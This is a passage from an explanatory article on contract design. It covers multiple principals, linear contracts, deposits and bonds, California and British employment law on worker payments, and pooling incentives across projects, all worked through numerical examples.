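The same setting also has a good equilibrium. Suppose there are ten principals, offers come in steps of 0.01, and the agent can gain 1 from job B or C. Of the eight principals who want job A, seven offer 0.13 and one offers 0.10, for a total of 1.01, so the agent does job A. If any of the eight cut her offer by 0.01, the agent would be indifferent, and under the paper's tie-breaking rule he would switch to job C, the costliest. Each of the eight therefore keeps her offer unchanged. But the principals would have to agree on how to divide the 1.01, and Alon and colleagues compare this to a bargaining problem that economists have not resolved in decades.

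Welfare can be lost in every equilibrium even with a single principal, who has nobody to coordinate with. In the example below, which uses their construction, the designer knows that the principal values each outcome at 3 or more. The principal actually values the worse outcome at 3 and the better one at 28.

| Action | Chance of the better outcome | Cost | Welfare | Lowest offer for the better outcome | Principal's average gain |
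|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate effort | 0.2 | 3.25 | 4.75 | 23.31 | 0.94 |
| Full effort | 1 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 27.06 | 0.94 |

The principal offers 3 for either outcome, the agent idles, and welfare is 4 instead of 5.5. More effort would raise welfare, but the higher offers needed to induce it would cost her slightly more than she would gain. With *q* actions, welfare in such cases can be as low as about (*q* + 1)/(2*q* − 1) of the maximum, which is 11/19 for ten actions and approaches one half as *q* grows. Alon and colleagues do not know whether a worse example exists.

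Both settings pass the existence test, so a VCG contract with all the properties would recover the whole loss. In the three-action case above, with a constant term of 3, the principal pays 25.5 on average for full effort and keeps 2.5 instead of 1. The agent gains 3 either way. First-price contracts are therefore worth considering mainly where the test fails.

### A fixed menu

The two-action example fails the test if the principal's values can be any non-negative numbers. Under a first-price contract, she would report that failure is worth nothing to her, and the agent would work only if she offered at least 2 for success. So in practice she chooses between offering 2 and offering nothing.

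A designer can get the same result without any strategic reporting by posting a menu. The principal may buy work for 2, which she pays only on success, or she may let the agent idle for nothing. If success is worth *v* to her and failure is worth nothing, she buys work when

*v − 2 ≥ v/2, which means v ≥ 4.*

Work is the best action when *v* is at least 2, but the agent idles when *v* is between 2 and 4. The loss is largest just below 4, where welfare is about 2 instead of 3. If *v* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6, average welfare is 2 under the menu and 2.17 at best, a loss of about 8%.

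No other truthful rule that assigns one action to each report does better while keeping payments non-negative and the principal willing to sign.

1. If two reports both lead to work, they must have the same average payment, or the principal would always make the cheaper report. The same is true of idling. So the rule amounts to one price for work and one for idling.
2. A principal who values both outcomes at zero cannot pay anything without losing. Work costs at least 2 under limited liability, so her report must lead to idling, and the price of idling must be zero.
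3. Any other principal can make that same report and get idling for free. If success is worth *v* to her and failure nothing, she accepts work at a price of *P* only if *v* − *P* ≥ *v*/2, which means *v* ≥ 2*P*.
4. *P* is at least 2, so work never happens when *v* is below 4. The menu gets work in every case where *v* is 4 or more.

Lotteries do not help either. Suppose the rule makes the agent work with probability *x*. The average payment is then at least 2*x* and the extra value to the principal is *xv*/2, so she accepts only if *v* is at least 4, as before.

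The minimum payment for each action depends on the agent's costs and probabilities, not on the principal's values, so the designer can offer any single principal the same menu, which lists every action at its minimum payment, and let her choose. She never loses, since idling is free, and she has nothing to misreport. The amount of welfare this menu secures follows from research on an even simpler type of contract.

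### A share of the proceeds

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of what the outcome is worth, such as a 20% commission on sales. If the share is between 0 and 1 and every outcome is worth at least zero, the payment cannot be negative.

In the three-action example, where the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7, giving the agent half the value pays him 0, 0.5 or 3.5. He gains 1 from either moderate or full effort, so by convention he chooses full effort, and the principal keeps 3. A one-quarter share leads him to choose moderate effort and also leaves her 3. Her best contract of any kind leaves her 3.5. If she gave him the whole value, he would always choose the best action, but she would keep nothing.

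Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen worked out in 2019 how much a principal can lose by using only linear contracts. In the worst case, when the agent has *n* actions, the best contract earns her *n* times as much as the best linear one. This factor grows no faster than the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected values, or between the highest and lowest costs. A large loss therefore requires many actions and a wide spread of both values and costs.

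In a worst-case example for linear contracts, three actions produce expected values of 1, 10 and 100 at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2, so their welfare is 1, 1.9 and 2.8. Under a linear contract, the principal must give the agent a 0.9 share of the value to induce the second action and a 0.99 share to induce the third. She therefore keeps exactly 1 with each of the three actions, while a nonlinear contract can earn her almost the full 2.8 if the outcome probabilities are suitable.

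The upper limits also hold when the comparison is with the best welfare, so with *n* actions some linear contract always earns the principal at least 1/*n* of that welfare. The fixed menu earns her at least as much as any linear contract, and total welfare is never below her own gain. The menu therefore achieves at least half the best welfare with two actions and at least a third with three. In the two-action example, it achieves two thirds.

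Alon and colleagues left open the problem of finding contracts that always satisfy individual rationality and limited liability and approximately maximize welfare. The menu solves this problem for a single principal, although its approximation guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows.

The guarantee for linear contracts also weakens when the principal does not know the agent's costs and abilities. In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) found that when the agent can be one of several types, the worst-case loss from linear contracts grows in proportion to the number of types. The bad cases involve exponentially small values, so the money at stake in them is tiny. Finding a contract whose loss grows more slowly than the number of types is NP-hard, so more complicated contracts offer little improvement that a computer could find quickly.

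#### Robustness

In 2015, Carroll gave another reason for using linear contracts. In his model, the principal knows some of the actions the agent can take, but the agent may have others, and she judges a contract by the least it could earn her. The best contract by this standard is linear.

In the three-action example, the principal's usual best contract pays the agent 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, and he gains 0.5 from full effort. Suppose he also has a free action that produces the best outcome slightly more than one time in six and is otherwise worthless. He prefers that action, and the principal keeps only about 0.67. If she instead gives him half of the output, he can always gain 1 from an action she knows about. He will then take an unknown action only if it pays him at least 1, which means it must produce at least 2 on average, so she is sure to keep at least 1. Raising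 his share to about 0.58 increases her guarantee to 1.07, the highest any contract can give.

Zuo assumes instead that the principals know the average outcome of each action but not how outcomes vary around it. If a contract pays a share of the outcome plus a fixed amount, the average payment depends only on the average outcome, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it. For any set of contracts the principals might offer, there is a set of this form that is at least as good for every principal in the worst case.

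The result does not make the principals' choices efficient. Suppose that an effort of *a* costs the agent *a*²/2 and produces a total value of *a*, which *n* principals share equally. The efficient effort is 1. If each principal sets the share she pays the agent, Zuo's equilibrium formula gives an effort of 1/(*n* + 1).

| Number of principals | Agent's effort | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
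| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 56% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 17% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 2% |

Each principal offers little because she hopes the others will pay. Shares can also turn negative when principals set them separately. If one of two principals gets the whole value and the other gets nothing, the formula gives them shares of 2/3 and −1/3. The second principal then collects a third of the output from the agent, who pays it out of what the first principal gives him. Zuo's model allows this because its floor applies only to the total payment.

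All these results also assume that everyone knows what the outcomes are worth. If a principal's value is private, a share of it can only be calculated from the value she reports, so she will understate it, as she would in a first-price contract.

### Outside money

With outside money, the designer can have both the best action and honest reports, but the contract gives up budget balance. In the two-action example, the principal pays 1 on success, which is her average payment in the auction-inspired contract. The agent receives 2 on success, which is his minimum payment, and an outsider supplies the difference of 1. Nobody pays anything after a failure. The principal has no reason to lie, the agent works whenever he should, and no payment is negative.

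On average, the outsider never has to supply more than the minimum payment, because the auction-inspired contract never charges a principal a negative amount on average. For the hundred shop owners whose ceilings are all zero, the outsider supplies the whole 2, which is small compared with the surplus of 299. A town council might consider this a good use of its budget. The subsidy does not reduce welfare, but part of it goes to the agent as rent.

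Budget balance also reduces efficiency when several agents work on one project. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a single principal who gives each agent a share of the project's value. An agent works only if his share is at least his cost divided by the value his work adds, and without outside money the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

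Suppose that each of two agents adds 1 to a project's value at a cost of 0.6. Each needs a 0.6 share of the value to be willing to work. The two shares add up to 1.2, more than the whole value, so the principal can employ only one agent. Welfare is then 0.4, compared with 0.8 if both worked. If an outsider contributed 0.4, a fifth of the project's value of 2 when both work, the principal could employ both.

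Aharoni and colleagues found that the principal's interest often does not conflict much with welfare. If no agent adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one, she can earn at least a fifth of the best welfare any affordable team could reach. If the agents' efforts reinforce each other, her share can be arbitrarily small.

### Several principals and several agents

Shi and colleagues combine the two problems. Each principal has a private value for a project's success, and each agent chooses whether to work at a publicly known cost. The chance of success depends on who works. A broker with no interests of his own collects money from the principals and pays the agents, but only if the project succeeds. Using a broker means the designer sets 50 payments instead of 600 when there are 20 principals and 30 agents. If the broker's budget balances, the principals can instead pay the agents directly,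 with the same result for everyone.

The broker lets the designer treat the two sides separately. A rule can be truthful for the principals exactly when a higher report never lowers a principal's chance of benefiting from the project. Her average payment is then the sum of each rise in that chance multiplied by the report at which it happens. In the two-action example, the chance of success rises by one half where work begins. She therefore pays 1 on average if work begins at a value of 2, as efficiency requires, and 2 if it begins at 4, as in the fixed menu, which is just enough to pay the agent.

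#### A contract that needs a subsidy

In Shi and colleagues' first contract, the broker adds up the values reported by the principals, who all benefit from the project, and uses the sum as a spending limit. He then looks for the team with the highest chance of success that he can afford within that limit. Shi and colleagues prove that the result is within a constant factor of the best that the limit allows. The constant in the proof is over 6,000, because finding the best team is computationally hard and the contract uses an approximation. With only a few agents, the broker could compare every possible team, and the factor would be 1.

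The principals' payments may not cover what the agents receive. Suppose two principals each value success at 1, and a single agent can make success certain at a cost of 1. The spending limit is 2, so the broker employs him. With only one principal the limit would be 1, which would still be enough, so neither principal is pivotal. Neither pays, and the broker has to cover the agent's cost of 1 from another source.

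#### What budget balance rules out

Shi and colleagues also prove that no deterministic, truthful contract with a balanced budget can guarantee any fixed fraction of what is possible when the spending limit is at least the highest single value. Their proof compares two possible values of one principal, while any others value success at zero. With convenient numbers, it uses these two agents:

| Agent | Chance of success he adds | Cost | Pay he needs on success |
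|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Senior | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

If the principal values success at 1, the broker can afford only the junior agent, and she must pay her whole value. To achieve anything in this case, a contract has to offer him at a price of 1. If she values success at 10, the broker can afford the senior agent, but again only if she pays her whole value, which leaves her nothing. She would do better to report 1, get the junior agent, pay 1 on success and keep 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 on average. A truthful contract therefore cannot give her the senior agent, and the project produces an average value of 1 instead of 9. More extreme numbers make the ratio of these two values as small as one likes. Randomised contracts do better, but with *n* agents they too can fall below 2/*n* of the benchmark.

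Shi and colleagues measure the principals' total value without subtracting the agents' costs, so their results are weaker evidence about welfare than they seem. At a value of 10, the senior agent produces 9 on average and costs 9, so his work adds nothing to welfare. The junior agent produces 1 at a cost of 0.1, for a welfare of 0.9, and no team does better. The contract that fails by their measure therefore maximises welfare, the measure VCG contracts use. The costs in the proof for randomised contracts have the same feature, so neither proof shows that a balanced budget must lose most of the welfare.

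#### Excluding principals

A designer can collect more from the principals if he can stop those who do not pay from using the result. Suppose that two shop owners each value success at 5 in the two-action example, and those who want the work done share the price of 2. If both pay, each keeps 4. But if one claims success is worth nothing to her, the other still prefers to buy the work alone, since 5 − 2 is more than the 2.5 she would get without buying it. The first owner then gets the booking system for free and keeps 5. If the programmer can lock her out, she gets nothing by lying, so she pays her share.

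Exclusion is wasteful because letting another owner use the system costs nothing. With one principal, the designer could offer a choice between work at a price of 2 and no access. The principal would then buy work whenever success is worth at least 2 to her, which is efficient. If success is worth less than 2 to her, she would get nothing, although an idle agent would have succeeded half the time at no cost. If her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6, average welfare is 2, the same as under the menu with free idling. Exclusion is also impossible for some projects, such as street lighting.

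#### The randomised contract

The broker's randomised contract uses exclusion to balance its budget. Suppose that five owners value success at 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3.

1. The broker tosses a coin for each owner and gets one group with values of 6, 5 and 3 and another with values of 4 and 3.
2. He finds the most that a single price could raise in each group. In the larger group, a price of 5 raises 10 from two owners. In the smaller group, a price of 3 raises 6.
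3. The group that could raise more wins, and it has to raise the other group's figure, which is 6.
4. He shares the 6 among as many members of the winning group as will pay an equal part. All three will pay 2.
5. He uses the 6 to employ agents and excludes the losing group.

No owner in the winning group can change the 6. An owner in the losing group could win only by reporting far more than her value, and she would then have to help raise 10. If an agent can make success certain at a cost of 5 and the project otherwise fails, welfare is 14 − 5 = 9, compared with 16 if everyone had been included.

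The principals who keep access always hold at least a certain fraction of the total value, about a tenth when there are 100 principals. With probability at least one half, the group's target is also at least a quarter of what a single price could raise from two or more of all the principals. Together, these bounds put the result within a factor of the benchmark proportional to the logarithm of the number of principals, however many agents there are. With 100 principals and the best choice of team, the contract achieves at least a twentieth of the benchmark on average.

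The benchmark is weak because it assumes a budget of only a quarter of that single-price revenue. It is zero with a single principal, and it may be far too low when one principal values the project much more than the others. The contract therefore only partly answers the open question of Alon and colleagues. It always satisfies individual rationality and has no negative payments, but it requires exclusion, which their model does not allow. It covers only projects that either succeed or fail, and it approximates the principals' value, leaving out the agents' costs. It remains open how much welfare a contract can guarantee without negative payments or outside money when there are several principals who cannot be excluded.

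## Taking a deposit or fee from the agent in advance

If the agent has some money, he can pay a deposit before he starts, and the designer does not have to subsidize him or settle for a worse action. Instead of owing a charge after a failure, the agent loses his deposit. His average pay stays the same, and the designer does not have to collect money from him after he fails.

In the two-action example, where the agent can work at a cost of 1 or idle and succeed half the time, a contract with a deposit runs as follows:

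1. The principal reports her values.
2. If idling is the best action for those values, nobody pays anything.
3. If work is best, the agent pays her 1.
4. The agent chooses what to do.
5. She pays him 2 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

Net of the deposit, the agent receives 1 on success and −1 on failure. He has already paid the deposit when he chooses whether to work, so it doesn't affect his choice. Working gives him a payment of 2 minus 1 for his effort, or 1, and idling gives him ½ × 2 = 1. He is indifferent, so by the usual convention he works. Over the whole contract he breaks even, which is enough for him to sign.

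The contract is also truthful. A report that calls for work costs the principal 1 on average, and any other report costs her nothing. If success is worth *v* to her and failure is worth *u*, she prefers work when

*v − 1 ≥ (v + u)/2, which means v − u ≥ 2.*

Work has the higher welfare under exactly the same condition, so an honest report gets her the action she wants.

The contract still violates limited liability as Alon and colleagues define it, because a failure leaves the agent 1 poorer than he began. It does satisfy a looser constraint under which an agent with savings of 1 can lose at most 1.

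### How large a deposit

The auction-inspired contract pays the agent 1 on success and −2 on failure, so the agent must deposit 2 in advance, then receives 3 on success and nothing on failure. The principal gains the same amount on average under either contract. The same choice arises in the three-action example, where the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

| Example | Contract | Deposit | Later payments |
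|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action | Smallest deposit | 1 | 2 on success, 0 on failure |
| Two-action | Auction-inspired | 2 | 3 on success, 0 on failure |
| Three-action | Smallest deposit | 0.5 | 3 for the best outcome, 0 otherwise |
| Three-action | Auction-inspired | 4 | 0, 1 or 7 |

With one principal, the auction-inspired deposit rises with her report and is 9 if success is worth 10 to her. The smallest deposit stays at 1 for every report at which the agent is supposed to work.

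With two actions and two outcomes, the smallest deposit equals the rent the agent would earn under limited liability, so he pays for that rent in advance. In the earlier case where an idle agent succeeds nine times in ten, he must deposit 9 to do work that costs him 1.

A larger deposit, paired with a larger payment on success, gives some protection against a designer's mistakes. Suppose an idle agent actually succeeds 60% of the time, but the designer believes the rate is 50%. With a payment of 2 on success, idling brings the agent 1.2 and working brings him 1, so he idles. With a payment of 3, idling brings 1.8 and working brings 2, so he works.

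The larger deposit also puts more of the agent's money at risk from bad luck. In the three-action example, an agent who makes full effort but gets the middle outcome loses 0.5 under the smaller deposit and 3 under the larger one, besides the cost of his effort.

A franchise fee is a payment of the same kind. A shop operator pays a brand's owner in advance for the right to run a branch, then keeps much of what the branch earns. The arithmetic is the same whether the parties call the 2 paid on success a returned deposit plus a wage of 1, or a bonus that follows a fee of 1, but employers, workers and courts treat these descriptions differently.

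### Problems that a deposit leaves

An agent without savings could try to borrow the deposit. Suppose a lender advances 1 and wants 1 back, but can collect nothing after a failure. The agent gets 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 if he works and ½ × (2 − 1) = ½ on average if he idles, so he idles, and the lender loses ½ on average. To break even, the lender would have to ask for 2, which is everything the agent can earn. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) similarly argue in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* that a worker who can go bankrupt has no more reason to avoid defaulting on a borrowed bond than he had to avoid being caught shirking without one.

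As the earlier two-principal examples showed, a deposit does not help an agent who loses on average either.

The agent also has to trust the principal with his money. The model assumes that everyone can see the outcome, but if only the principal can, she saves 2 by falsely declaring a failure. She would be equally tempted if she had promised 2 without taking a deposit, but the agent would then lose only his effort, worth 1, instead of 2. With deposits, a principal with no real project could also profit just by collecting them. Under the auction-inspired contract, a false declaration saves her 3, which is another reason to prefer the smaller deposit.

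A neutral third party could hold the money, return it after a success and give it to charity after a failure. The principal would then pay only 1 on success, so lying would save her 1 instead of 2. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, doubt that this is enough, because an employer who gains nothing from a forfeited bond can still threaten to have it forfeited unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. In the example, an agent who has succeeded would lose 2 if the principal declared a failure, so the principal can demand almost that much from him.

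Shop owners and a programmer are fairly safe from this, since anyone can see whether a booking system crashes on opening day. The danger is greater when the contract depends on one side's judgment of how hard the other worked, as it often does in employment.

### Bonds or higher pay

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied how a government can keep its inspectors from taking bribes. One way is to pay them so well that they fear dismissal. Suppose a bribe is worth 100 to an inspector, who has a one in four chance of being caught and keeps the bribe even then. To deter him, the job must be worth at least 400 more to him than his best alternative. The government can recover this premium by charging him an entrance fee of 400 when he takes the job, or by requiring him to post a bond. The premium is a rent, and the fee does what the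 deposit does in the two-action example.

Shapiro and Stiglitz asked what happens in a whole labor market if firms pay the rent and charge no fee. In their model, workers either make an effort or shirk, and firms catch shirkers only some of the time and fire them. If every worker could walk into another job at the same wage, dismissal would not hurt and everyone would shirk. To prevent this, a firm has to pay at least

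*unemployment benefit + cost of effort + (cost of effort / q) × (b/u + i).*

Here *q* is the rate at which firms catch shirkers, *b* is the rate at which workers leave their jobs for other reasons, *u* is the unemployment rate and *i* is the interest rate.

Suppose effort costs a worker 1 a year, a shirker is caught and fired after a year on average, a tenth of workers leave their jobs each year for other reasons, the interest rate is 5% and there is no unemployment benefit. To deter shirking, the wage must be at least 3.05 when unemployment is 5%, and 2.05 when it is 10%. The required wage grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero, so some people are out of work in equilibrium. They would accept a lower wage, but firms would expect them to shirk at that wage.

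A bond would remove the need for unemployment. In the same example, a worker who would forfeit 1 when caught has no reason to shirk, even if he could find another job at once. Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why firms do not ask for one. Workers may not have the money, and a firm that holds a bond gains by claiming the worker shirked. They consider the second problem more fundamental, because a court cannot easily check how hard someone worked.

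The same problem affects pay that rises with seniority. Such pay is equivalent to level pay from which the firm withholds a bond in the early years and returns it later, so the firm is tempted to fire workers just before it has to start returning the bond. A firm that pays a high, level wage has no such temptation, since it would have to pay a replacement just as much. Concern for its reputation restrains a dishonest firm somewhat, but job seekers often do not hear about earlier dismissals and cannot tell which were justified.

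### Why employees seldom post bonds

The economist Lorne Carmichael objected in 1985 that firms could still take whatever cash their new workers have. If a job pays more than is needed to attract people, they will queue for it, and the firm can charge them a fee for it. A lack of money would limit the size of the fee, but it would not explain why most firms charge nothing.

Dickens and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking why firms spend so much on watching their staff. In their model, a worker who posts a bond has no reason to shirk if

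*bond ≥ gain from shirking / chance of being caught.*

If ordinary management catches one shirker in fifty, a bond of fifty times the gain from shirking is enough to deter it. A larger bond costs the firm nothing, so a firm that could set any bond would not pay for extra monitoring.

American firms behaved very differently. In 1983, about 7% of private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors, even on a narrow definition. Security and other measures against losses cost 168 large retailers, on average, 0.42% of their 1985 sales. Estimates of employee theft still ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Dickens and colleagues concluded that something limits bonds, and they considered four candidates:

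- **Cash.** Most workers have some liquid assets, yet up-front bonds and entrance fees are rare, so a shortage of cash cannot be the whole explanation.
- **Dishonest firms.** If workers' distrust were the main limit, large firms with good reputations could demand bigger bonds and pay less. In fact, large firms pay more at every level of experience.
- **The courts.** American and English courts refuse to enforce a charge that exceeds the damage done, and a bond of fifty times the gain from shirking could easily exceed it. But if firms often ran into this limit, there would be many lawsuits about it, and outside the termination of franchises there were few.
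- **Morale.** Asking for a bond signals distrust, and workers who feel threatened may do less than they would have done unasked. Managers may also refuse to impose a punishment that they find excessive.

They suspected that morale and fairness matter most. The evidence is indirect, coming largely from surveys and from ruling out the other explanations. In one 1986 survey, most households thought it unfair to auction a job among qualified candidates.

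Their comparison with rental markets can help a designer decide when to ask for a deposit. Firms that rent out bicycles or cars ask for deposits because the threat of never renting to a careless customer again is weak. A landlord, who deals with a tenant for longer, may prefer a rent slightly below the market to a huge deposit, because the tenant then doesn't want to lose the lease. By this reasoning, a deposit suits a freelancer who works only once for each client better than it suits a permanent employee.

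### What the law allows

The courts' rule against penalties would probably not affect the deposits in the two-action example, because a failure costs the principal 3 and the agent forfeits only 1 or 2. More generally, an auction-inspired contract never charges the agent more than the amount by which the outcome's value to the principal falls short of what she expected from the chosen action. But the principal reports these values herself, and a judge might want better evidence of her loss.

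Employment law adds stricter limits, which vary by place. In Great Britain, under section 15 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer may receive a payment from a worker only if a statute or the worker's contract requires or authorises it, or if the worker has agreed to it in writing beforehand. An employer can therefore meet this condition by including a deposit in the contract from the start.

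California is much stricter. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 402*, an employer may not demand or accept a cash bond from an employee or job applicant unless that person is entrusted with property of equal value, or regularly receives goods to deliver or sell and pays for them afterwards. Neither exception covers a bond against the failure of a project.

Where California does allow a cash bond, it guards against the employer keeping the money. Under Labor Code section 403, the employer must put it in a savings account from which neither side can withdraw without the other's signature. Section 404 entitles the worker to get it back with interest once he has returned the employer's property and fulfilled the agreement. Under section 405, an employer who mixes the money with his own or uses it for anything other than the bond is guilty of theft.

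These sections cover employees and applicants, but not genuinely independent freelancers. California's newer law on "stay-or-pay" terms has a wider scope. These terms require workers to pay if they leave, often to cover the cost of their training. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), they have become more popular as states and the federal government have proposed bans on clauses that stop people from joining a competitor.

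California enacted its ban in October 2025 as Assembly Bill 692. Morgan Lewis' *California Bans Stay or Pay Employment Clauses* (2025) described it as the most comprehensive law of its kind to date. The ban was due to cover contracts made from January 1, 2026, but on September 30, 2026, the governor signed Assembly Bill 1697, which moved the date to January 1, 2027 and cancelled the ban's effect for 2026 (text in CalMatters, 2026). Legislators wanted to give employers another year to rewrite their contracts.

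For contracts made on or after that date, an employer may not require a worker to repay a debt, or charge the worker any penalty, fee or cost, because the work relationship ends. Workers include anyone a business permits to work on its behalf, and the forbidden charges include retraining fees, quit fees and lost profit. An employer who breaks the rule owes each worker actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

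The ban is on charges for leaving, so its wording does not obviously cover a deposit that the agent forfeits because a project failed. It does restrict a designer who wants to keep the agent bound until the outcome is known, since a charge for leaving would be the natural way to stop an idle agent from quitting before the project fails.

The law makes exceptions, including one for a bonus that the employer pays in advance and partly reclaims if the worker leaves early. The terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The employer can reclaim money only if the worker resigns or is fired for misconduct. The retention period cannot exceed two years, and the debt must fall in proportion to the time served and carry no interest. A worker who receives $12,000 for staying two years and resigns after eighteen months would owe at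 most $3,000. The worker must also have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of the period instead, with no obligation to repay it.

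## Pooling results across projects or over time

An agent without savings cannot post a deposit, but if he works on several projects, the pay he hopes to earn on one can serve as a deposit for another. The principal also gets more evidence of whether he worked. An idle agent may be lucky once but is unlikely to be lucky five times in a row, so it takes less money to make idling unattractive.

### One payment for several projects

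In the two-action example, work costs the agent 1 and always succeeds, while idling succeeds half the time, so the minimum payment for work is 2. Suppose the agent takes on *k* separate projects of this kind, and the principal makes a single payment, *P*, only if they all succeed.

If he works on everything, he gains *P* − *k*. If he idles on *j* of the projects, they all succeed with probability 1/2ʲ and he still spends *k* − *j* on the others, so he gains *P*/2ʲ − (*k* − *j*). He therefore works on everything if, for every *j* from 1 to *k*,

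*P ≥ j / (1 − 1/2ʲ).*

This requirement gets stricter as *j* rises. The first project he neglects costs him half of *P*, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, but each saves him the same 1. If he gains by neglecting one project, he gains more by neglecting them all, so the designer only has to rule that out. Setting *j* equal to *k* gives

*payment = k / (1 − 1/2ᵏ) and total rent = k / (2ᵏ − 1).*

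| Projects | Payment if all succeed | Total rent | Total rent with separate payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.16 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 10 | 10.01 | 0.01 | 10 |

No other contract without negative payments has a lower expected cost. An agent who idles on everything still gets *k* successes with probability 1/2ᵏ, so under any such contract his expected pay is at least that fraction of a hard-working agent's.

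The saving from pooling can lead the principal to pay for work she would otherwise forgo. With one project worth 3, she prefers to let the agent idle. With two such projects, she pays for work on both, because she then keeps 6 − 2.67 = 3.33, compared with 3 if he idles. The value of success above which she pays for work falls from 4 in the fixed menu to 2.67 with two equally valuable projects and 2.06 with five, close to the efficient threshold of 2.

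The pooled contract is a test that an idle agent passes with probability 1/2ᵏ. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, limited liability likewise sets the payment for failing the test to zero.

Pooling reduces the rent more slowly when idling is hard to detect. If an idle agent succeeds nine times in ten, the rent is 9 for one project and still about 5.4 in total for ten pooled projects, compared with 90 if each of the ten is paid for separately.

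Pooling also exposes the agent to more risk when good work can fail. Suppose that work succeeds 90% of the time and idling 45%. Idling still halves the chance of success, so the average pay for five projects is the same 5.16. But all five succeed only 59% of the time, so the principal must promise 8.74 for five successes, and an agent who works on all five gets nothing 41% of the time.

### Where the saving disappears

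The calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If five booking systems run on one server and an idle programmer's systems either all crash or all run, he passes the test half the time. The payment rises to 10, and the principal saves nothing by pooling.

Pooling also requires one agent to do all the work. With two agents on two projects, each would need 2 to work, even if the principal paid only when both succeeded, because idling would still halve an agent's chance of pay. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) recounts a similar point about lending that Diamond made in 1984. An entrepreneur with two projects can raise more money than two entrepreneurs with one each, because the income from a successful project can repay investors when the other fails. A bank that assigns its projects to separate employees loses this advantage.

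The agent's option to idle on only one project matters again when the projects differ. Suppose work on either project costs 1 and always succeeds, while an idle agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Separate payments for success would have to be 10 and 1.11. A joint payment, made only if both projects succeed, has to be 10, because an agent who neglects just the first project saves 1 and lowers his chance of being paid from 1 to 0.9. The joint payment saves the principal 1.11 and leaves the agent a rent of 8.

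Investment funds face this problem when they base the manager's pay on the whole portfolio instead of on each deal. In the model in *Optimal Design of Limited Partnership Agreements* (2021), investors can use the payout on one project to reward effort on another. In some cases, they must also pay enough to stop the manager from working only on the easier project.

Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, found that pooling can also lead a principal to overload a manager. This happens in the two-action example if success is worth 5 on one project and 1.5 on another. Work on the second project adds 0.75 to its expected value and costs the agent 1, so he should idle on it. But adding it to the pool raises the payment only from 2 to 2.67, so the principal gains 0.75 for an extra 0.67. She will therefore ask for work that costs more than it is worth,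 which a VCG contract would not induce.

### Principals who share their results

The projects can also belong to different principals. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies principals who each have their own project with the same agent, such as hospitals in one city that use the same ambulance company. The principals see each other's outcomes and write one joint contract, with no negative payments, to maximise their total gain.

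The gain can be large even with two principals. Here is a project of the type used in their proof, with success worth 100 and failure worth nothing:

| Effort | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Full | 97 | 1 | 100 | 3 |

A principal on her own must pay 98.89 on success to get full effort, because if she paid less, the agent would switch to moderate effort and save 89. She keeps 1.11, and asking for less effort would not earn her more. Two such principals together keep 2.22 out of a possible 6.

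If the principal pays only when both projects succeed, 194.02 is enough to get full effort on both, and the principal keeps 5.98. Reducing effort on one project puts the agent's pay for both at risk, so his only tempting alternative is to make no effort at all, which almost never gets him paid.

The principals' gain here rises by a factor of 2.7. Bhaskar and colleagues show that with *n* possible actions and more extreme numbers, the factor can come arbitrarily close to *n*. It cannot exceed *n*, because a principal on her own can always get at least 1/*n* of the welfare. Cooperation does not help principals who pay the agent a fixed share of the value, since a share of the total is the sum of the separate shares.

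With many identical projects, the principals can keep nearly all the welfare, whatever the project. They promise a fixed sum, equal to the agent's total cost plus the cost of one more project, and pay it only if the mix of outcomes across the projects is close to what the best action would produce. With *k* projects, the fraction of welfare they fail to capture shrinks at least as fast as √(log *k* / *k*), up to a constant.

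That is slow, and the agent can still neglect some projects without failing the test. For 10,000 copies of the two-action project, the proof only rules out neglecting more than about a tenth of them. A VCG contract requires exactly the best action, so this contract would not qualify.

#### Finding the best joint contract

For identical projects with few actions and outcomes, a computer can find the best joint contract quickly, because it only has to count how many projects ended in each outcome. If the projects differ, the problem is NP-hard, even when each has only three actions and three outcomes.

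The proof uses projects that the agent can do in either of two ways, or neglect. The minimum payment has the same form as before,

*minimum payment = k / (1 − φ),*

where *φ* replaces 1/2ᵏ. It is a product of one number per project, which measures how easily an idle agent could produce the same result. Choosing the best combination of methods therefore means finding a set of numbers that multiply to a given target, a problem already known to be hard.

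#### Limits on cooperation

A principal may not want her payment to depend heavily on someone else's project. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore consider joint contracts that stay close to a sum of separate payments, each of which depends on only one principal's outcome. Their result depends on how they measure closeness.

- If the joint payment may differ from the sum by at most a fixed amount, cooperation helps little. In the example above, a limit of 0.01 means that the two principals can keep no more than 2.67.
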